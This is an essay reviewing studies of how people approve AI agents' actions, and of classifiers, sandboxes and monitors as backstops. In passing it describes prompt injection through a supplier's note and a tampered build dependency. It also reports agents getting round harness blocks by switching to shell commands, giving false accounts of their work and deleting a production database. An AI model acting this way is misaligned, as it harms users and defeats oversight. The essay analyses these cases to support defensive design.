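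Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published how often only the tester or only the classifier blocked a command, and the remaining figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
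| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943. Adding the tester therefore raises the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous. A person is a weaker backup if they tend to miss the same commands as the software.

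If users could overrule every block and answered as these testers did, only the 137 commands (13%) that both the testers and the classifier blocked would have been stopped. People would probably take more care if they knew that a classifier had objected, but Anthropic didn't test this. This matters in practice because Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

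Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but each tester faced only one, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it would explain only about 12 percentage points of the misses, since about 83% of testers missed the command early on.

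The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. That probably made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in this test. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but have no practical use. The 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic published earlier came from different data. Still, the classifier's lead in catching dangerous commands is far too large to be chance, since sampling error on the testers' rate is only about two percentage points either way.

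### A simulated day with an assistant

People stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. None of its 113 participants worked in the software industry. They supervised a fictional assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other 7 were overreach.

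One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead. Another 35 people first wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared.

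| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 48% |

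The airport call counted as overreach because nobody had requested it, but most participants evidently didn't mind it. Excluding that call, the group with a prompt for every action blocked 68% of the overreach. The 59.6% figure therefore partly measures whether participants agreed with the researcher about which actions went too far.

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval did (95% interval 8 to 32). They stopped so little by themselves mainly because 114 of the 140 rules (81%) were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to the user. But that doesn't explain why people who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group.

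Stricter people's bans left more permissive people answering the prompts, but this can explain only part of the difference. If the rule-writers had been as strict as the other group, they would have approved about 99 of their 245 overreach actions. Their bans and standing permissions settled 46 of those actions. Even if all 99 approvals were among the remaining 199, the approval rate would be 50%, not 67%.

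The researcher added some rule-writers after random assignment had ended, but these late recruits don't explain the gap either, since the shortfall was 25 points among those assigned at random. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky actions, though the study didn't test this. Rule-writers also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

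For a third group, of 44 people, a model let 8 required actions through and sent the other 10 actions to the user, including all 7 overreach actions. This raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach actions, no more than those who answered every prompt, though the result might differ over a longer day.

### Prompts that show the consequence

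Some requests look harmless unless the user knows what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

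The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
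| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last prompt, for example, users read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt didn't label this a violation, so users still had to compare it with their own instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising the facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

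With the best prompt, people also refused 14% of harmless requests. Real users would probably not keep refusing that many if unsafe requests were rare, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk in that case.

### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

| Test | Bad actions among those shown | Bad actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session, dangerous command | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not published |
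| Simulated day, prompt for every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Malicious requests, short description | 6 in 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Malicious requests, consequence stated | 6 in 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The bad actions were much rarer in the coding sessions, so the prevalence effect may explain much of the gap. Under signal detection theory, an ideal user who told overreach from required actions as well as people did in the simulated day would stop about three quarters of the bad actions if 7 in 18 actions were bad, but only about a tenth if 1 in 50 were. This doesn't show that the testers reasoned this way.

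The wording also differed. Anyone can understand a prompt about permanently deleting an old work timesheet, but only someone who knows the syntax can tell what a command does. Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence that content matters, because refusals rose from 45% to 76% while the share of malicious requests stayed at half.

Session length probably matters less. Some testers saw 50 or more prompts, compared with only 18 in the simulated day, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

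The kinds of harm also differed. Participants in the simulated day made decisions about spending, privacy and publicity, on which they already had preferences. Five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described unrequested actions much like those they later saw, which probably put them on guard. Their only task was also to supervise the assistant, whereas the testers had joined a coding study.

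No experiment here varied only the share of bad actions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The 13.6% figure seems the closer guide for a developer approving raw commands through a long session, although a developer with real files at stake may take more care. The 59.6% figure is closer to what an alert user of a consumer assistant might manage in the first few minutes.

### Checking that misses the fault

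People can fail to catch an agent's mistake even when they look for one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants inspected finished code, so they had minutes to judge it and could run tests.

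Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases, although they checked more than the required minimum in 65. One defect made a billing function ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. In 23 cases, participants did no more than run generic checks, such as rerunning the example, or ask the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in 5 of these they didn't realise what it meant.

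People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they supervised agents. In 34 of the 43 failed cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also increased their false confidence. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that 75.3% felt confident about perceiving AI risks, but only 2.7% identified that an agent was deceiving them.

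Skill mattered more than confidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, by their own ratings of their Python ability.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may also have contributed.

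### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watched an agent work instead of approving each step. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing eight others. The tasks took place on websites with dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. The study counted letting the recording play as approval and skipping the task as disagreement.

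Tang and colleagues write that people fell for fewer manipulations in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. In their own table, however, avoidance rose in only 10 tasks, stayed the same in 4 and fell in 2. Average avoidance across the tasks was 72% when people browsed alone and about 85% when they supervised the agent. Some of the gain may have come from the agent itself, which the researchers had chosen because it was the best at avoiding manipulation.

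People supervising an agent often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They concentrated on the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One participant hadn't seen the other products because the agent had already selected one. People reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone.

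Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. That is encouraging for rare prompts at important moments, but each session lasted only about an hour and the researchers ran it over a video call.

### Checks at intervals

A user can also check an agent's work every few steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated where such checks would save the most time. If each step succeeds with probability p, the first error falls on the mth step after a check with probability p^(m−1)(1 − p). An early error wastes a lot of time if nobody finds it until the end, because the user has to search every step and the agent has to redo everything from the error onwards.

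Suppose an agent makes a mistake on step 2 of 8, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes less than the 80 seconds it saves. The researchers' model compares every possible schedule of checks in this way, accounting for how likely each error is.

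In an experiment on when to check an agent's work, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both spaced checks and a single check at the end. Spaced checks cut the average completion time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

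These results apply to an agent that often fails. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the agent would complete only about a third of tasks without error, and six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. Nobody in the main study approved every step, so the study can't show whether spaced checks are better than per-action approval.

The study also measured time, not safety. Its model assumes that a user who checks will notice an error, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also counts only the time needed to redo a step, and some actions can't be undone. If step 2 sends a confidential file to the wrong person, a check after step 4 can't prevent the disclosure.

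## Where approving an agent's action differs from heeding a warning

Researchers have only recently begun to test agent approvals directly, so writers on agents often rely on older studies of warnings, sometimes carelessly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval prompts to browser warnings and claims that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. But the study it cites is about security analysts and their alarms. Browser telemetry showed lower click-through rates and couldn't show whether users had read the warnings.

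Even an accurate figure from research on warnings may not apply to agents, because answering an approval prompt is a different task from heeding a warning. Some of the differences cause the older findings to underestimate how well people will handle agent approvals, but more of them cause the findings to overestimate it.

### Prompts that don't claim danger

A malware warning identifies a specific danger, but most approval prompts show only that an action is of a certain type. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's original default settings required approval for every file write and shell command. The user therefore has to judge whether each action is dangerous, which is more like inspecting luggage for weapons than obeying an alarm.

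Studies of warnings are too optimistic a guide to approval prompts, because people can obey a warning without understanding it, as many did after Chrome's 2015 redesign. Users can't handle approval prompts the same way, since refusing every action would mean getting no work done. Research on searches for rare targets is a better guide, and it predicts that users will miss more harmful actions.

Findings on the cry-wolf effect may overstate how much unnecessary approval prompts reduce trust, though. A prompt to approve a harmless test run doesn't falsely warn of danger, so it gives the user less reason to distrust the next prompt.

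### Fewer and subtler errors

As agents improve, their users have fewer harmful actions to catch. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful actions in every 10,000 and its user catches 20% of them. A better agent proposes only one, and its user, who has had less practice, catches 5%. The number of harmful actions that go ahead falls from 8 to about 1 in every 10,000, so the user is much safer. But the user now stops a harmful action only once in every 200,000 actions, down from once in every 5,000, while answering just as many prompts.

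The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because an agent's makers will probably fix the obvious ones first. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, between 8% and 75% of participants fixed a hidden defect, depending on the defect. If agents made only subtler mistakes, the average catch rate could fall substantially even if people checked as carefully as before.

People who approve an agent's actions may not check them as carefully over time. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues examined an AI system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983, when she wrote that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply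 this idea to agents and argue that long use of AI wears down the critical thinking that oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for people who approve commands.

Alarm experiments probably overstate how well people will supervise a very reliable agent, because real dangers were much more common in those experiments.

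### Work the user has asked for

A warning urges people to stop what they are doing, whereas an agent proposes the next step. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it, therefore leads people to leave a site when a browser warns them but to click "Allow" when an agent
 asks for approval. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. An approval prompt also always shows the agent's choice first, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring.

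The user has also asked for the work, so approving the next step seems consistent with having delegated the task, and refusing it delays the result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent not benefit from its output, which is impossible when a developer works alone.

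Doctors interrupted by a prescribing alert are in a similar position to people approving an agent's action, because they have already chosen the drug. Hospital findings may therefore apply better to approval prompts than browser findings, which are too optimistic on this point. However, the agent studies haven't separated people's wish to be consistent from their wish to finish the job.

Knowing the task can also protect the user. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of practitioners said they were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task. This caution should help when an agent asks for bank records while fixing a test, but not when a harmful step looks like part of the fix.

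### New text in a familiar box

Each approval prompt can show a different command, which might slow habituation, as varying the design of warnings did in the eye-tracking study by Vance and colleagues. But the warnings in that study changed colour, gained symbols or moved, whereas in approval prompts usually only the text changes, and the box and the "Allow" button stay the same.

Hossain and colleagues cite research by Böhme and Köpsell in which people accepted consent dialogs without weighing them carefully when the dialogs resembled familiar ones. The commands an agent asks people to approve are often similar too. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the agent kept asking for similar ones.

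The older findings may therefore slightly overstate how much each extra prompt reduces attention, but they understate the total reduction, because an agent can show far more prompts in a day than participants in the phone experiment saw. The agent experiments so far haven't tracked people's gaze over a long run of approval prompts, so we can only guess how much the changing text helps.

### Effects the command doesn't show

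Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling Rust programs. The project relies on outside code that an attacker has altered. During the build, that code reads the user's SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings. The approval prompt shows only the build command, so even someone who knows Rust well and reads the prompt carefully has no reason to refuse.

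Hossain and colleagues found that people sometimes approve unsafe requests even when the evidence is on the screen. Participants who saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps approved 10 of 40 unsafe requests (25%) when the request itself revealed the violation and 29 of 80 (36%) when they had to connect the request with earlier steps. These groups are small, so the difference could be due to chance. Participants scored 57% for comprehension when the prompt gave only a short description of the action and 82% when it stated the consequence.

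Users may not realise how much they are missing. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

The remedies proposed in habituation research will therefore help less with agent approvals than that research suggests. A jiggling box or a highlighted phrase can bring back a reader's attention, but it can't show what a build script will do. A dangerous approval is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because a fresh and careful reader might have made the same choice.

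### Explanations written by the agent

Google could test the wording of a certificate warning on thousands of people before using it. An agent writes a new explanation for each action, and nobody checks it before the user sees it. A good explanation could tell a developer that an unquoted tilde stands for the home directory. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, its explanation may repeat the mistake, and an attacker's hidden instructions could influence both the command and the explanation.

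Zhong and colleagues studied reports of agents misusing files. Where a report showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These figures come from cases that people chose to report, and they concern what agents wrote after the damage, so they don't show how often the explanation in an approval prompt is wrong.

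*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. According to research that Hossain and colleagues cite, explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the advice easier to verify. If an agent describes a command only as "This removes temporary files," the user has to trust the description. A list of the files lets the user check it, provided that the harness, rather than the agent, produces the list.

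Because of this difference, the older findings on warnings may be too pessimistic when an honest agent explains commands its user doesn't know, but they are too optimistic when the explanation comes from an agent that is mistaken or under attack.

### What a refusal settles

A user who turns back at a browser warning usually avoids the risk, but an agent that is refused an action may look for another way to finish the task. Zhong and colleagues found cases in which the harness denied an agent's file-reading tool access to a file, and the agent read the file with the shell command `cat` instead. When the harness blocked the deletion tool, agents could use `rm`.

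If a user catches a harmful request 60% of the time and the agent tries three routes to the same result, the user will stop all three only about 22% of the time, assuming each catch is independent. In practice, an earlier refusal might put the user on guard, or the third request might look harmless because it uses a different command.

When a user refuses an action, the agent may try another way to do the task. Users often want this, but they may not be able to tell whether the new approach is acceptable. The practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* whose agent carried on after several refusals didn't know whether its new approach respected them. Counting each obeyed warning as a success, as some studies do, would therefore overstate how well refusals work with agents.

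### Harm beyond the user's own work

A mistake at a browser warning mostly puts the user's own data at risk, but a mistaken approval can let an agent email a client's records to the wrong company or delete a database that a whole team uses. In 42% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harm reached beyond the agent's project, for example to system files, other personal files, and passwords or keys. The owner of a leaked key can replace it but cannot undo the leak.

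Research on browser warnings underestimates the risk of approving an agent's actions, because the same miss rate can do much more damage. Research on hospitals and cockpits is a closer match, since doctors and pilots also make decisions that affect other people. But doctors and pilots have training and a professional duty of care, and their employers decide who may do the job, while anyone with a subscription can approve an agent's actions.

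Higher stakes may make people more careful. In the same survey, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it use full administrator rights. Users with such rules don't have to judge each prompt from scratch, but the rules work only if the prompt makes clear that the action would break one.

### The best case that the comparison fails

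People who see a browser warning can do little except obey it or click through, whereas developers can shape an agent's work before, during and after each action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. On this view, a 97% approval rate is a poor measure of oversight, because most oversight happens outside the approval prompts. The fact that developers reject many plans and interrupt agents at work supports this.

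*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that only the user, not a filter, can say what they meant, how much risk they accept and what else depends on a file. A developer often knows whether a folder matters, whereas a browser user can't tell why a certificate has failed. A developer following the agent's work has the same advantage as an air traffic controller who is already watching the aircraft.

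This is a good argument against treating approval rates as a measure of carelessness, but it is weaker evidence that harmful commands get caught. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, the same assumption that let participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues hand over faulty work. Rejecting bad plans also doesn't help when a sound plan leads to a disastrous command.

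### The best case that it understates the problem

The differences compound because a user has to succeed at several steps in turn to stop a harmful action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user reads half of the prompts carefully, recognises half of the harmful actions they read about, and refuses 90% of those they recognise, and that 80% of those refusals prevent the action. The user would then stop 18% of harmful actions. Making the user read every prompt carefully would raise that figure only to 36%. Research that deals mainly with attention can therefore make the problem look easier to fix than it is.

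Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that hardly exists with browser warnings. Companies can use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and easy-to-skim plans, which would make later mistakes harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

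They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants with more experience of agent tools were no better at fixing hidden defects, so use alone may not teach people what to look for. But participants improved after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Whether users adapt probably depends on whether they find out what they missed.

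### Which older findings carry over

| Older finding | Does it apply to approval prompts? |
|---|---|
| Attention falls with repetition | Yes, though changing text may slow the decline |
| People miss more dangers when dangers are rare | Yes, and harmful agent actions are probably rarer than the targets in most experiments |
| People keep checking unreliable alarms if they can | Only if a quick check reveals the action's effect |
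| People answer alarms about as often as they prove true | Only if a filter chooses which actions need a prompt |
| Steering people towards the safe button raises adherence | Poorly, because the safe answer differs from prompt to prompt |
| Particular click-through and override rates | No, because they depend on the product and on how often danger is real |

Three predictions hold despite all these differences. The first is that people will scrutinize prompts less as they see more of them. Repetition, overload and a sensible judgement that most prompts are harmless all reduce scrutiny, so the prediction doesn't depend on knowing which matters most. The phone experiment, the code reviews on GitHub and Anthropic's test support this prediction. None of them shows how quickly scrutiny would fall for a developer whose own files were at risk.

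People will also approve many of the rare harmful actions. Inattentive users will miss them, and attentive users will approve them if they need strong evidence to refuse or can't see what a command does. This is the safest prediction because it holds even for people who aren't yet tired of prompts.

Finally, users will look for ways to stop the prompts. Pilots switched off terrain warnings, Windows users asked for exemptions, and many agent users have written broad allow-rules. Some harnesses run commands in a sandbox and, if one fails, ask whether to rerun it outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind led users to disable the sandbox, which removed a protection that worked without anyone reading a prompt.

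## Approval designs that follow from the evidence

### Confining the agent

Because people scrutinise prompts less as they see more of them, the most direct remedy is to make most prompts unnecessary. One way is to run commands in a sandbox, where they don't need prior approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on every script or program that a command starts. A prompt appears only when a command needs access beyond those limits.

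The sandbox has to limit both network and file access. A hijacked agent with free network access could send out any keys it could read, and one with free file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Together, the limits also contain attacks that an approval prompt wouldn't reveal. For example, malicious code that ran during a `cargo build` couldn't change the user's command-line settings or send a stolen key to an unapproved server.

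In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report how people answered the remaining prompts or how much harm the sandbox prevented, but its protection doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

The main danger with a sandbox is a boundary in the wrong place. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read and damage any project it can write to. The command sandbox also doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* traces the deletion to a sandbox that let the agent write to production systems during development work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that confinement should reflect how much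 oversight users can provide, and notes that even an approved server can be used to leak data.

### Approving a plan or a boundary

A harness can also ask the user to approve a plan at the start and then let the agent carry it out without further prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they consider them. Developers most often intervene because an agent has misunderstood the task, so Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin. The agent experiments so far haven't compared approving a plan with approving each step.

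The agent may not do what the plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it performed. One agent's list gave 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July, an error that approving the plan wouldn't have caught.

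A plan gives more protection if it includes limits that the harness can enforce, such as a folder, a recipient or a spending cap. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a system called Conleash, which reuses an earlier approval only for the same tool and only when the inputs stay within set limits. Of the 16 participants, 13 had previously used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. All 16 said they would trust Conleash over a model's judgement if the two disagreed, though this preference doesn't show that Conleash is safer.

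Reusable rules may also save less effort than they seem to. In the simulated day with an assistant, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but did not reliably save time once the researcher counted the time spent writing them.

### Screening actions by risk

Graded hospital alerts and cockpit inhibition are both meant to reserve interruptions for problems that need a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea in three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do commands the user has narrowly allowed. Edits inside the project also run, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier.

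The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. This makes it harder for a persuasive explanation or an attacker's hidden instructions to influence the decision. It also means the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

Screening is based on alarm research, which found that people respond more to alarms that are usually true and miss more dangers when dangers are rare. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did. The test didn't show that people read the few remaining prompts more carefully. In the simulated day, people who saw only screened prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw every prompt.

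When the classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred the user's consent. In Anthropic's example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier may treat this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite a shared project's history.

### How escalating more actions can catch fewer dangers

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the simulated reviewer's chance of catching a danger on the nth review is

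r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their performance declines. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 70% of dangers at the 40th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

The simulation uses 125 actions. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly, a reviewer who saw all 125 would catch about 48% of them. A reviewer who saw only 80 would catch about 65% of the dangerous ones among them. Escalating only 80 actions would therefore be safer as long as the guard, the software that decides what to escalate, let through less than about a quarter of the dangerous actions without review. Each harmless action the guard doesn't escalate leaves the reviewer more attention for a dangerous one that may come later.

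The paper's simulation shows the same pattern for reviewers with different capacities. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 does best when the guard escalates 72% of actions, which lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the guard escalates everything. Escalating less also helps against an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 26% of routine actions instead of 88%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

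The paper simulates reviewers rather than studying people, so the harm it finds from too many reviews follows from its assumption about how reviewers tire. The simulation also classes 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, a far higher share than in everyday use, and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The model is a good reason to stop escalating obviously harmless actions, but it can't be used to set the share of actions a company should escalate.

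The paper also measures how far three reviewers, all language-model personas, agree on which actions are risky. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, and the reference labels for the simulation were one author's judgements. If people do differ this much in the risk they accept, no single threshold for prompts will suit everyone.

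### Spacing the checks

Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of reviews by choosing when to ask for one. Their method counts the time the user takes to confirm that the work so far looks right. If it doesn't, the method also counts the time the user takes to find the error in the steps since the last check, the time to tell the agent how to correct it, and the time the agent takes to redo everything from the faulty step onwards. The method works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each point. Each step can have a different chance of success.

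Suppose an agent's task has four steps. Confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that redone steps succeed, and leave out the time for giving a correction, which is the same whenever the check happens. If the first step goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the repair takes 85 seconds: 5 to inspect that step and 80 to redo all four. A check after step 2 reduces this to 45 seconds. Weighting each possible first error by its probability gives the average time for checks and repairs:

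| When the user checks | Each step succeeds 90% of the time | Each step succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After step 4 only | 27.2 s | 7.5 s |
| After steps 2 and 4 | 24.4 s | 11.5 s |
| After every step | 30.0 s | 21.0 s |

One extra check saves time with the less reliable agent but wastes time with the more reliable one, so the method recommends fewer checks as agents improve. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, spacing the checks also made each one 38% shorter on average, because users had fewer steps to consider.

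Because the method minimises time rather than harm, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Users may also dislike a schedule that doesn't match their expectations. Many participants thought filling a shopping cart was too simple to need frequent checks, although the agent often got it wrong.

### Showing consequences and whether they can be undone

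With fewer prompts to review, users have time for better ones. The most effective prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested states an action's consequence and links it to the evidence. The facts in the prompt come from a monitor that records what the agent does, not what it writes about its actions. When the agent creates a file, the monitor records every source that may have gone into it, so a report made from raw invoices remains linked to them. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports that the effect is unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

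People spent about twice as long on this prompt as on a short description and reported a heavier workload. At 33 seconds each, 50 such prompts would take about 28 minutes. A prompt this slow might be reasonable for the few commands that still need approval after confinement or screening, but not for every command.

A prompt based on a monitor's findings can't alert users to violations the monitor misses. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so prompts based on its findings would have shown users nothing wrong in the other 13 cases. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions automatically, which cut the rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor's findings may therefore prevent more harm when used to block actions automatically than when shown to users, although these tests used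 different tasks from the study with people.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt show whether the user can undo an action. A prompt could also preview which files the action will touch, as Wu and colleagues propose, but the idea that previews improve decisions is still a hypothesis. They also propose checkpoints that let users reverse an agent's mistakes, such as deleting a folder, so that users don't have to catch every problem in advance. Checkpoints can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

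### Extra effort for the gravest actions

For the few actions that could do the most damage, the harness can impose a delay, make the user type a confirmation or ask for a reason. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that blocking the risky button helped people notice important text, and in the hospital trial, a hard stop changed prescribing far more than a phone call did. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking the approver questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest that people record their own decision before seeing the agent's, to avoid anchoring. They don't test these proposals in the paper.

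The value of a typed confirmation depends on what the user has to type. Before an agent runs `rm -rf ~`, typing the full path of the home directory would show a developer what the tilde means, while typing "yes" adds little beyond a click.

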